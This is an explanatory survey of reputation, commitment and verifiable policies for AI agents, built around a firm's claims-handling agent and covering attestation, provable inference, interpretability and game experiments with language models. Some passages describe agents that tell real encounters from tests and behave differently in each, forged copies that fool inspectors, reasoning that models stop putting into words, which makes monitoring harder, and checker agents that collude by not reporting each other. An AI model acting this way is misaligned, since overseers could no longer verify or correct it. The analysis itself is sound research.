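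Luo and Wolitzky prove that a patient defender can still secure a payoff of 0.9 if it loses less by fighting after a warning than by fighting without one. Opponents can then reason that a defender who has to show a certain number of fights will fight when doing so is least harmful to it, which is when attacks are real. This reasoning fails if the defender loses less by fighting when there was no attack. If opponents also think that commitment is unlikely, the defender's payoff is close to the minimum they can hold it to, which is 0.28 when ignoring a detected attack is worth 0.2.

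The same test works for claims. Suppose paying any claim costs the firm 1, disputing an invented claim costs 1.5 because the firm usually wins, and disputing a sound claim costs 4. If 40 of 100 claims are invented, refusing exactly those 40 costs 20 more than paying every claim, while refusing 40 at random costs 80 more on average. Readers who see 40 refusals can therefore infer that the refused claims were mostly invented. If honest claimants gave up easily and cheats fought hard, the costs would be reversed, and readers should draw the opposite conclusion.

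Luo and Wolitzky also require that readers of a log not give too much weight to other commitments that would produce the same log. This is a concern with software because it is as easy to instruct an agent to "refuse 40% at random" as to "check the evidence."

Like the 1992 result, their result concerns what a patient player earns counting from the start, and the reputation may still wear out later. An agent that pays sound claims has many payments in its log, so one payment to a cheat hardly stands out. The reasoning behind the result that reputations eventually vanish therefore seems to apply, and each concession would harm the agent less as its reputation grew. If unannounced model updates sometimes produced an agent that really was committed, they would counteract this, as replacements do in the model of Ekmekci and colleagues.

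Readers may also learn about an agent from sources other than its log, such as leaked instructions or tests on a similar model. Mailath and Samuelson examine this for the firm that chooses between high and low effort, this time assuming that customers observe its effort exactly. In each period customers also get a hint, which the firm can't influence, about whether the firm is committed. If the hints are right 60% of the time, reputation still guarantees a patient firm a payoff of about 1.8, compared with 2 from commitment. At 70% the guarantee falls to about 1, which the firm could earn without a reputation, and at 78% there is no guarantee.

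## Whether the policy an agent shows is the policy it follows

A readable policy would let claimants avoid the errors and gaps of a log, but only if the firm's agent follows it. The firm could show a false copy, show the real policy in a form that claimants cannot interpret, or show a real, clear policy and then let a person or another program act differently.

Even a firm that pays under pressure has a reason to publish the rule "refuse every demand." This hurts firms that do refuse, because claimants who can't tell the two kinds of firm apart will trust the published rule less.

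### Getting the true copy

Work on programs that read each other mostly assumes that each has the other's real code. Optimists expect very capable agents to give counterparts copies of themselves to examine at length. Such agents may also find ways people can't foresee to authenticate those copies. But the same ability would help an agent forge a convincing copy, and nobody knows whether forgers or inspectors would gain more as agents improve.

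Even if the firm lets a claimant read everything on the machine it is talking to, that machine could hold an altered copy of the agent while the original runs somewhere else. There could also be offline copies that start up on a set date. A digital signature doesn't rule this out, because it only shows that whoever holds the key signed the message, and a firm that holds the key can sign the output of any program.

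The key therefore has to be kept where the firm can't reach it. An outside company could run the agent on its own server and vouch for it, or several parties could build an inspector together so that none of them can bias it. Trust can also pass along a chain, in which the claimant trusts an auditor, the auditor trusts the server company, and the server company has checked the firm. But if each link is reliable 90% of the time, a chain of three is reliable only 73% of the time.

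### What attestation and proofs of computation can show

Hardware attestation uses a security chip with a signing key that the manufacturer built in. As a machine starts up, the chip computes a short code from each piece of software before it runs, and signs the result. A counterpart compares the codes with those of the software it expects. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a company blog post, describes a scheme that Anthropic and Pattern Labs published in June 2025, in which a server releases cryptographic keys only if the codes match. Anthropic presented the scheme as an early sketch.

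Attestation shows which software started on a particular chip, but not what that software will do. It also misses any instructions or memories the agent picks up later, unless the chip measures those too, and it depends on the chip being intact. According to noze, Nvidia's own paper on secure computing with its H100 chips leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. This is a problem in the claims example, because a firm that runs its agent on its own premises has ample opportunity to tamper with the hardware. noze adds that the log is what companies can show an auditor today, and that Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't log model calls until the customer turns logging on.

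A cryptographic proof of computation doesn't require trust in the firm's hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users can't reliably tell which model wrote a good answer, so without such a proof a routing service could secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the text on the way. With Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, the provider first publishes a commitment, a small file that ties it to one exact set of model weights. The provider then sends each reply with a proof that the committed model produced it.

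Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts (MoE) model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token (a short piece of text).

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, once per 16 million requests |
| Proving a request of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on one H100 chip |
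| Downloading | 6.5 MB once, then about 19 MB per request |
| Checking the proof | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Overhead compared with running the model normally | 72 to 94 times |

Nobody would pay that overhead for every chat message, but a serious dispute could justify it. If the firm's agent uses one cent of computing to answer a demand, the proof brings the total to less than a dollar, and the claim may be worth a thousand dollars.

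The team used the proof checker Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, meaning that false statements don't pass. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

A valid proof is also limited evidence of an agent's policy, because it covers one reply that the model has already given, and a claimant wants to know about the next one. The firm could help by running the committed model on a sample demand and proving that the model produced the answer. But the same weights will behave in opposite ways under the instructions "refuse every demand" and "avoid disputes at any price," so the firm would also have to commit to its prompt and the agent's memory.

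Proofs may be more useful for facts than for policies. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) announced its launch on November 9, 2026, with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a British research funding agency. In its example, a manufacturer's agent is looking for a supplier. A supplier's agent claims that the supplier meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable, but the records behind these claims are confidential and the two have never dealt with each other. CCTI wants to tie such data to its source by attestation, then let the supplier prove what follows from the data without disclosing it. It also plans to develop ways for agents to prove their reasoning. CCTI's expectation that agents will reach deals this way that they would otherwise miss is still a hypothesis.

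Verification usually needs effort from both sides. The manufacturer and the supplier both want a deal, so each will check the other's proofs. An extortionist can prove that it will carry out a threat only if its target examines the proof, and the target may do better by refusing. Promises to cooperate should therefore be easier to verify than threats, except for threats that a simple device can carry out in plain view.

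### Reading a trained network

A claimant with a true copy of an agent's policy still has to understand it. The agent's prompt and memory are ordinary text, but its weights are billions of numbers, and no single number corresponds to a rule such as "pay if the claimant sounds angry."

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside such networks. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models completely, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact, but has moved over the past year towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Both teams have full access to their own companies'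 models, so a claimant with only a few hours to inspect someone else's model is unlikely to do better.

Tools for inspecting models are improving but remain partial. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, into readable sentences. Earlier tools produced complex output that still needed interpreting. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly. Even a good technique would describe what a model computes on one input, whereas a claimant wants to know how the model will act on inputs it hasn't seen.

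One could also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A log entry that includes the agent's stated reasons for paying will also be less useful if the agent doesn't write down its real reasons.

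The claimant could run the copy instead of trying to understand it. If the copy refuses all of 300 test demands, the claimant can be 95% confident that the agent pays fewer than one in 100 demands of that sort. But Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that an agent can behave as it likes on any input outside the test set, so testing restrains it only if it can't tell real encounters from tests. For instance, the firm's agent might look up every order number in the firm's database. If a claimant tested a copy with invented orders, the copy would refuse every demand, even though the real agent pays real customers.

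### From output to act

Even a perfect reading of a program only shows what the program will output. Clifton gives the example of a program that outputs the decision to press a button, which is different from somebody pressing it.

In the claims example, suppose the firm's agent follows a rule to refuse every demand, and claimants can read that rule, but an employee must approve each decision before it goes out. Changing a refusal to a payment saves the firm 2, so a claimant who knows the employee can do this will make the demand despite the rule. The firm is then no more committed to refusing than it would be without the agent.

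The firm could also set up a second agent before the inspection to secretly settle with anyone the first one turns away. A claimant who inspects the first agent would find nothing wrong.

One remedy is to give a simple program sole control of the money. A contract on a blockchain could pay out only if a courier's database shows that a parcel was late. Anyone could read a thirty-line contract, and the firm couldn't override it. But a rule that simple covers few disputes, and nobody can correct its mistakes. If the database wrongly lists the parcel as on time, an honest customer gets nothing, even if the firm wants to pay.

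### Programs that know only part of each other

In practice, counterparts will therefore often have only partial information about an agent's policy. They may know its model family, or have tested it a few times. Duclaux and colleagues adapt the theory of programs that read each other's code to this situation.

In their model, a program receives a belief about the other program instead of its text. The belief is a list of the programs it may be facing, with a probability for each, and it depends on which program the other owner submitted. If the belief always identifies that program with certainty, the game is fully transparent. If the belief is the same whatever the other owner submits, it contains no information, and each owner is in effect choosing a move.

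Under full transparency, the strict program cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will. When it has only a belief about its opponent, in the form of a list of possible programs and their probabilities, it looks for such a proof for each program on the list. It then adds up the probabilities of those that pass and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level, called its caution. Suppose it believes that it is facing a copy of itself with probability 0.7 and a program that always defects with probability 0.3. With a caution of 0.5 it cooperates, and with a caution of 0.8 it defects. The fully transparent version was impossible to exploit, but this one can be exploited because it may cooperate with an opponent that turns out to be the defector.

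Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information about a program can be useless. Suppose each owner can always replace its program with one that makes whatever move the owner wants and that the other side can't distinguish from the original. Then, if owners don't choose programs at random, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the game without inspection, so both sides defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Inspection doesn't help, however much it reveals, if none of that information depends on what the program will do. For example, a claimant might learn the firm's model, its vendor and the length of its prompt without learning whether the prompt instructs the model to pay or refuse.

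If a firm changes its policy this morning, its log of last year's disputes stays the same, so a claimant who has only the log can't detect the change. The log can still restrain the firm, but only because tomorrow's claimants will see today's decision in it.

To find out how much transparency cooperation needs, Duclaux and colleagues ran an experiment with eight simple programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and several that search for proofs. Each program got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a program that defected against a cooperator got 3 and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers generated beliefs about the opponent's identity in two ways, one based on how differently programs behave and the other on how differently their code is written. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about that identity that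 the belief removes. For each of 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution, they worked out the equilibria and simulated populations in which higher-earning programs become more common.

Cooperation rose abruptly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs based on behavior, both sides defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. If all eight programs are equally likely beforehand, identifying one takes three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to slightly less than one and a half answers.

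Less cautious programs needed less transparency. At a caution of 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for beliefs based on behavior and 0.07 for beliefs based on code. Programs with a caution of 1, which cooperate only if they are certain, needed full transparency. Below the thresholds, populations ended up defecting, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling.

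If real agents behaved like this, better inspection could make no difference for years and then suddenly matter a great deal. It would never be enough for agents that require certainty, because nobody can fully read a large neural network. But the eight short programs are very different from language models, and even some of the results for these programs depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. Duclaux and colleagues report the results under one answer. Under the other, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

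Duclaux and colleagues also consider cooperation a danger in the case that interests them most. AI developers sometimes use one agent to check another's work, and two agents that should report each other's misconduct may both do better by keeping quiet. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers control how much such agents can learn about each other. Following this advice would also make the agents harder to read for their counterparts, who would have to rely more on the record.

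### Combining an inspection with a log

How much claimants should rely on a policy that a firm shows them depends on how easily a firm can pass an inspection it should fail. Suppose a firm's agent is either tough, refusing nine demands in ten, or soft, refusing one in ten, and a claimant thinks both are equally likely. The firm shows a tough policy. A tough firm can always do this, while a soft firm passes the same inspection with probability, say, 0.1.

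Passing then multiplies the odds that the firm is tough by 10. A soft firm pays nine times as often as a tough one, so each payment in the log divides the odds by 9, and each refusal multiplies them by 9. The claimant makes a demand when the chance of a refusal, *q*, is below one third, which happens when the odds that the firm is tough are below about 0.41.

| Chance that a soft firm passes inspection | *q* after inspection, with an empty log | *q* if the log also shows one payment | Recorded payments before claimants make demands |
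|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the inspection shows nothing) | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 0 (the inspection is perfect) | 0.90 | 0.90 | No number is enough |

The last column counts payments in excess of refusals. Each tenfold improvement in the inspection lets the firm make one more visible payment before claimants start making demands. Suppose 1,000 claimants read the same log and reason this way. If the inspection is uninformative, a firm with an empty log that pays once will face demands from all of them. If a soft firm passes the inspection only one time in 100, the first two payments lead to no demands. A visible payment is therefore most dangerous to firms whose policies nobody can verify.

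The chance of passing depends on every stage of the inspection. Suppose a soft firm has a 5% chance of getting away with a false copy, a 10% chance of hiding its real behavior from the tests, and a 20% chance of being able to overrule its agent unnoticed. If these are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 32%, and a single recorded payment is enough to attract claimants. A perfect cryptographic proof that the copy is genuine would lower this only to 28%, and one payment would still be enough. Locking the firm's payment account so that nobody can overrule the agent would help more, lowering the chance to about 15%, and it would then take two payments to attract claimants.

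The calculation assumes that the log describes the agent the claimant has inspected. Suppose there is an even chance that a recorded payment dates from an earlier configuration, which the claimant thinks was as likely to pay as to refuse. The claimant then expects to see such a payment with probability 0.3 if the firm is tough and 0.7 if it is soft, so the payment divides the odds by only about 2.3. A claimant who has not inspected the agent and sees one payment in the log now puts *q* at 0.34, which is just enough to keep it away. If every entry came with a proof like FlashProve's, claimants could check that the same model had made each decision, but the firm might still have changed the prompt between decisions.

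## Whether readable policies lower the stakes of a concession or shift them to the choice of policy

Suppose claimants can read the policy that the firm's agent actually follows, and nobody at the firm can overrule it. One view is that a concession in one encounter then has no effect on the others, so the firm loses only what it concedes. The opposing view is that anyone who reads the policy can see every concession the agent would ever make, so the whole audience reacts when the owner chooses the policy.

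### The cost of a payment and the cost of a clause

Claimants who have already read the policy behind a payment learn nothing new from the payment. In the earlier example with 1,000 later claimants, the payment then costs the firm only 1, instead of the 101 it could cost if the claimants had only the log.

Now suppose the firm's policy is to pay only proven claims, and the owner considers adding the clause "also pay anyone who threatens to complain to a newspaper." Any claimant can make that threat, so if 1,000 claimants read the clause, the firm will lose 1,000. They can all plan their demands before the log contains any payments. With logs, refusing became cheaper than paying only when there were more than twenty later readers. With a readable policy, one reader is enough, because that claimant costs the firm 1 if the policy is "pay any demand" and nothing if it is "refuse every demand."

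Readable policies can both lower the stakes of a concession and shift them to the choice of policy, because conceding and choosing a policy are separate decisions. Once the policy is fixed, a single payment puts none of the agent's reputation at stake. But the owner can have a great deal at stake in choosing each clause, depending on how many readers can meet its condition.

An owner who wants to make a single exception could add a clause that pays one named claimant. The clause itself costs only 1, because nobody else qualifies. But other claimants may conclude that the owner rewrites the policy under pressure, and ask for clauses of their own. If the edit raises each of 1,000 later claimants' chance of getting a clause by 0.1, its expected cost to the firm is 101, the same as for a recorded payment. Claimants then learn from the history of edits what they would otherwise learn from the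 log. Concessions stay cheap only if claimants know that the owner can't easily change the policy again.

### Three policies and their readers

Suppose 1,000 claimants read the firm's policy and 100 of them have proof.

| Published policy | Claimants with proof | Claimants without proof | Firm's loss on claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every demand | Make no demand | Make no demand | 0 |
| Pay proven claims, refuse all others | Make a demand | Make no demand | 100 |
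| Pay if nobody else is watching, otherwise refuse | Make a demand in private | Make a demand in private | 1,000 |

The flat refusal looks cheapest, though customers who read it before buying may go elsewhere.

A claimant who reads the firm's policy of paying in private knows that it can get a payment, even if it has never seen one. The policy would make sense if claimants had only logs, because they would see only refusals.

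How much a firm loses under this policy depends on how easily claimants can arrange privacy. If a private meeting costs a claimant 0.4, the claimant still gains 0.6, so all 1,000 ask for one. If a marketplace records every encounter automatically and avoiding the record would cost a claimant more than 1, nobody makes a demand, and the policy works as well as a flat refusal. A firm with this policy should therefore want a log it can't switch off.

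### The race to publish first

If the audience reacts to the policy, each side gains by publishing a hard policy before the other does. Clifton points out that transparency can help or harm in such commitment races. A country that monitors a rival closely will probably notice if the rival starts building a doomsday device, so the two are less likely to unknowingly commit at the same time. But a commitment is also more useful when the other side can see it, as when a driver in Chicken throws out the steering wheel, so transparency gives the rival more reason to build the device. Clifton leaves open when one effect outweighs the other. Among people, the law rules out some of these commitments. For example, someone who makes a threat usually can't ask the state to jail them if they don't carry it out.

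Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will give in to any commitment they already know about, so each wants to commit first. Concern for reputation often stops agents from giving in. For example, even a purely calculating child won't hand over lunch money if doing so invites more bullying. Kokotajlo expects reputation to restrain very powerful AI systems less, partly because a single threat could be so severe that giving in is worth the later trouble.

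The claims example has small stakes and a large audience, so the firm has good reason to resist. The same conditions give it a reason to join the race to commit first, since one published refusal turns away every claimant who reads it in time. Kokotajlo describes a similar pressure on agents that bargain by predicting one another's reasoning without any contact. When many others act on what they can see of an agent's thoughts, the agent can't bluff and has a constant incentive to commit before thinking for long.

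DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, models the timing of such commitments. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each choose a program that will bargain over some resource. Until both know which program the other has chosen, each can do one of three things at any moment:

- commit to a single program, or to a limit such as never accepting less than half
- open or close a channel, such as a trusted server, through which it learns what the other has committed to
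- prepare, for example by thinking longer or by finding better ways to commit

If Alice's program accepts no less than 50% and Bob's accepts no less than 70%, bargaining fails and each program takes its fallback action, which may be to fight.

A program can act differently depending on the circumstances. DiGiovanni's examples include whether the two sides' demands conflict and whether third parties are observing, as in the firm's policy of paying in private. A June 26, 2026 addition to *A high-level model of AI bargaining* also lists whether the other agent inspected the program before choosing its own program.

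The model assumes that all commitments are believable and that neither side has private information, but not that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. As DiGiovanni acknowledges, it leaves out reputational incentives because only two agents interact. It therefore explains why two agents might race to commit, but not how that race changes when many other agents can read their policies.

### When both sides publish hard policies

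Suppose the claimant is a company whose agent handles 1,000 claims against the firm. Each side publishes a hard or flexible policy that it can't change afterwards. The firm's hard policy is to refuse every claim, and the claimant's is to pursue every claim to the end. A side with a flexible policy gives in if the other's is hard, and if both are flexible, they settle each claim for half. The table shows the payoffs per claim, with the firm's first.

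| | Company is hard | Company is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is hard | −3, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Firm is flexible | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 |

Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will choose a hard policy. The firm then expects to lose 0.3 per claim with a hard policy and 0.55 with a flexible one. If the company thinks the same about the firm, it expects to gain 0.7 per claim with a hard policy and 0.45 with a flexible one. Both therefore publish hard policies, and all 1,000 claims end in disputes. The firm loses 3,000 and the company loses 2,000. Anyone can predict these disputes once the policies are public, but neither side can then prevent them.

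With these payoffs, each side chooses the hard policy whenever it puts the chance that the other will do so below 20%. If both choose it, the outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either side would have chosen the flexible policy if it had known the other would choose the hard one.

Reading the company's policy before choosing its own can backfire for the firm, as DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”*. If Alice can tell that Bob looked at her program first, she can take this as a sign that he intends to adapt to it, and demand more. In the claims example, the company could add the clause "pursue every claim to the end if the firm read this policy before publishing its own." A firm that looks is then certain to lose 1 per claim, while a firm that publishes a flexible policy without looking loses at most 1, so it gains nothing by looking. Each side may therefore choose not to read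 the other's policy, even though it could.

Writing the adaptation into the policy has the same weakness. A firm that publishes "refuse every claim, unless that would lead to a dispute" encourages the company to take a hard line. In the *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could have made its commitment revocable if the demands clashed, but might expect the other to exploit this by demanding more.

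A hard policy is more attractive when others will read it before choosing their own. Suppose the firm faces 20 companies with one claim each. Five have already published hard policies, and fifteen will read the firm's policy before choosing theirs. If the firm chooses a hard policy, the fifteen drop their claims, and disputes with the other five cost it as much as paying 15 claims. If it chooses a flexible policy, the fifteen choose hard policies too, and it pays all 20 claims. The firm therefore does better with a hard policy, even though a quarter of the companies already have one. If it faced a single company and put the chance of a hard policy at a quarter, it would do better with a flexible one.

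Past conduct might help each side predict the other's choice of policy. DiGiovanni doubts that it helps enough, because an agent may have revised the beliefs behind its earlier choices, and may have made those choices when much less was at stake. This doubt seems strongest for rare, large disputes. If a company files similar claims every month, its record is a better guide to what it will do next, so a log could still prevent some clashes between readable policies.

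A laboratory experiment with people also suggests that clashes needn't be common. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs divide 12 euros. One player proposed a division, and the other, the responder, accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both players could first commit to a minimum share, simultaneously and irrevocably. The refined theoretical prediction was that the responder would commit to 10 euros and the proposer wouldn't commit at all. Instead, both committed to roughly half, and the pairs lost almost none of the available money in the later rounds. Without commitments, pairs still lost a significant amount in those rounds.

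These players could practise against a series of partners, and an even split of 12 euros is an obvious compromise. A dispute about whether a parcel arrived on time may have no such compromise. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that both resolve to punish bullying but have slightly different standards for a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they end up at war.

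### Policies that soften only against each other

The conditional programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma can't settle such disputes directly, because they work only when both owners are aiming for the same outcome, mutual cooperation. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that in a bargaining problem, the two sides may disagree about which efficient outcome to aim for. Here, the firm wants the company to drop its claims, and the company wants the firm to pay them.

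DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose a different way to soften a policy. A safe Pareto improvement changes both sides' policies so that neither side is ever worse off, whatever policies they started with. One example is a renegotiation program, which contains an ordinary policy, possibly a very hard one, and follows it against everyone who doesn't use such a program. When two renegotiation programs meet, they compute the outcome their ordinary policies would produce and, if it would be wasteful, switch to a fallback that both sides prefer.

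In one example, two assistants are scheduling a meeting. Their owners have different favorite time slots, and a third slot suits neither owner well but is better than no meeting. If each assistant always insists on its owner's favorite, they never arrange a meeting. If a renegotiation program is added to each assistant's program, they still insist on the favorites first, but take the third slot when they clash.

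In the claims example, the fallback could be that the firm gives 1 to charity and the company drops the claim without payment. The firm then loses 1 instead of 3, and the company loses nothing instead of 2. Each does only as badly as if it had given in completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players who hold certain beliefs about each other will always be willing to use programs that guarantee them at least this much. The two sides don't have to think of the same fallback in advance, because each program can announce a set of outcomes it would accept, and the programs then choose one from the overlap.

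In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains why a renegotiation program, unlike a flexible policy, doesn't invite harder demands. The firm's program can check what the company would have done if the firm had no fallback. If the company pursues claims only against firms with a fallback, the firm's hard policy applies.

The check doesn't cover why an owner chose a hard policy. Suppose that without a fallback, each side publishes a hard policy one time in five, the rate at which neither gains by switching. They clash over 4% of claims, and on average the firm loses 0.6 per claim and the company gains 0.4. A fallback reduces each side's loss from a clash by 2, so if they keep choosing as before, both are better off by 0.08 per claim. But a clash now does so little damage that the hard policy is never worse than the flexible one. If both therefore always publish hard policies, every claim ends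 in the fallback. The firm then loses 1 per claim and the company gains nothing, so both are 0.4 worse off than without the fallback.

DiGiovanni compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. The agenda considers two conditions that a counterpart might insist on before accepting a fallback. Under participation independence, an agent must make the same demands as if the counterpart had not taken part in the fallback. A company that is equally hard on everyone can meet this condition. Foreknowledge independence also requires that the agent would have made the same demands if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't take part. The company in the example fails this condition because it became hard only when it expected a fallback. A claimant's agent can check the first condition by reading a program, but it can check the second only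 if it also knows how the owner chose the program. The agenda leaves open whether counterparts need the second condition.

An agent that checks only whether its counterpart has a fallback may treat every counterpart that has one more harshly. According to the agenda, one of the 2024 paper's programs also needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

The 2024 results extend to more than two players, but they assume that everyone chooses a program independently. Claimants who read the firm's policy before choosing their own violate this assumption. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without the assumption, but says this work needs more careful checking.

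The running example suggests that such an audience would look for a fallback that pays them. Suppose 1,000 claimants read that the firm refuses every demand but will give 1 to charity if a claimant with a matching program insists. They would gain nothing by insisting, so if making a demand costs even 0.01, they have no reason to do it. If the fallback instead paid each of them 0.1, all 1,000 would gain by adopting a matching program and insisting. The firm would lose 100, plus anything it still had to give to charity, although the same clause might have been a cheap way to end a dispute with a single opponent.

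## Whether current AI agents use records and policies when they have them

Theories of reputation and program equilibrium assume that agents read a log or a policy correctly and act on what they learn. Since 2025, researchers have tested what language-model agents do with such information, mostly in small games based on the prisoner's dilemma. These games measure whether agents help or cheat one another, and they rarely involve demands or threats.

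### Records compared with other ways to cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared records with other ways of getting agents to cooperate. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played four games in which self-interest leads to cheating, although everyone would do better if nobody cheated. Each model was told to earn as many points as possible, and they made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

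| Version of the games | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Players meet once | 0.07 |
| Repetition | The same players keep meeting and see their last three rounds | 0.59 |
| Reputation, simple history | Partners change every round, and each player sees its partner's last three rounds | 0.32 |
| Reputation, richer history | Players also see the rounds of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |
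| Mediator | Players can let a mediator, whose plan everyone knows, choose for them | 0.70 |
| Contract | Players can agree on payments that depend on their choices | 0.80 |

The score is 0 if the models earn what they would if everyone cheated, and 1 if they earn what they would if everyone cooperated. The models scored much lower with reputation than with repetition, although Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium with either. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a player could expect four more. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by cheating an honest partner, but loses 1 per round, or 4 on average, if every later partner punishes it. A good reputation was therefore worth protecting, but the models often failed to protect it.

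The richer history didn't help either. It scored lower than the simple history, but the gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so it may have made no difference. In theory, more context lets readers tell a justified punishment from cheating. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way they worded it, did more harm than good.

Two results from the follow-up tests in the prisoner's dilemma are harder to explain. With reputation, the models cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds and when another round was less likely. The second result is the opposite of what theory predicts, because a reputation is worth less when the game may soon end.

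The models punished cheating in the reputation games, where 80% to 100% of them cheated a partner who had cheated in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Partners lacked a record only in the first round, before anyone had cheated, so the models may simply have become more suspicious as the game went on.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which owners gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Repetition, mediators and contracts then all scored 0.99 or more. The researchers couldn't do the same calculation for reputation, which might improve too.

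### Longer memories

The finding about shorter histories agrees with a larger experiment on memory. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds. Each model played against copies of itself, with the same partners throughout. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, models cooperated less when they could see more of the history. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, the models cooperated at least 95% of the time however many rounds they could see.

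Liu and colleagues think that long histories prolong conflict. When one player cheats, perhaps by chance, and the other retaliates, both moves stay visible for dozens of rounds. To test this, they replaced the real history with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation largely recovered, so the history's content had reduced cooperation, not its length. The models also often did better when they answered without reasoning first.

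A complete log of an agent's disputes might have a similar effect on a counterpart that deals with the agent repeatedly. Economic models in which old records disappear support this, since a firm in them can recover from a concession only if others eventually stop seeing it. But Liu and colleagues didn't test strangers, who would read the log without having taken part in the disputes.

### Reputations that agents write themselves

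In other experiments, agents judge one another in words. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, which Hu and colleagues cite as a success under stable conditions. Twenty agents running GPT-4o mini met in pairs. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short judgment of its partner, gave the partner a score from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay in contact. It could also pass on gossip.

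The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving program, and invested money with partners who could keep more than they had promised. Ren and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
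| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points. The agents' own judgments accounted for nearly all of the effect, which makes sense in a group of 20 where agents can keep the partners they like. This is closer to dropping a bad partner after dealing with them than to checking a stranger's record in a shared log. The setup also helped, because Ren and colleagues gave some agents a concern for the common good at the start, and the system asked every agent to describe its own reputation, which may have reminded it to behave well.

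About 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive. Ratings on eBay are nearly all positive too, partly because buyers fear retaliation, but these agents faced no such pressure. A log that relies on them to report misconduct might therefore miss much of it.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested strangers more directly. In each round, one agent could give up something so that another gained more. No two agents met twice, and only the two involved saw what happened. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism. Zhu and colleagues ran the game with eight models, five times each, with and without the messages.

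| Model | Helped without gossip | Helped with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The three lowest figures with gossip varied a lot between runs, but every model helped more often when others would hear about it. This is good evidence that agents can take into account what strangers will learn. But when the number of rounds was known in advance, reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as Selten's argument about the last town predicts. Some chat models still helped.

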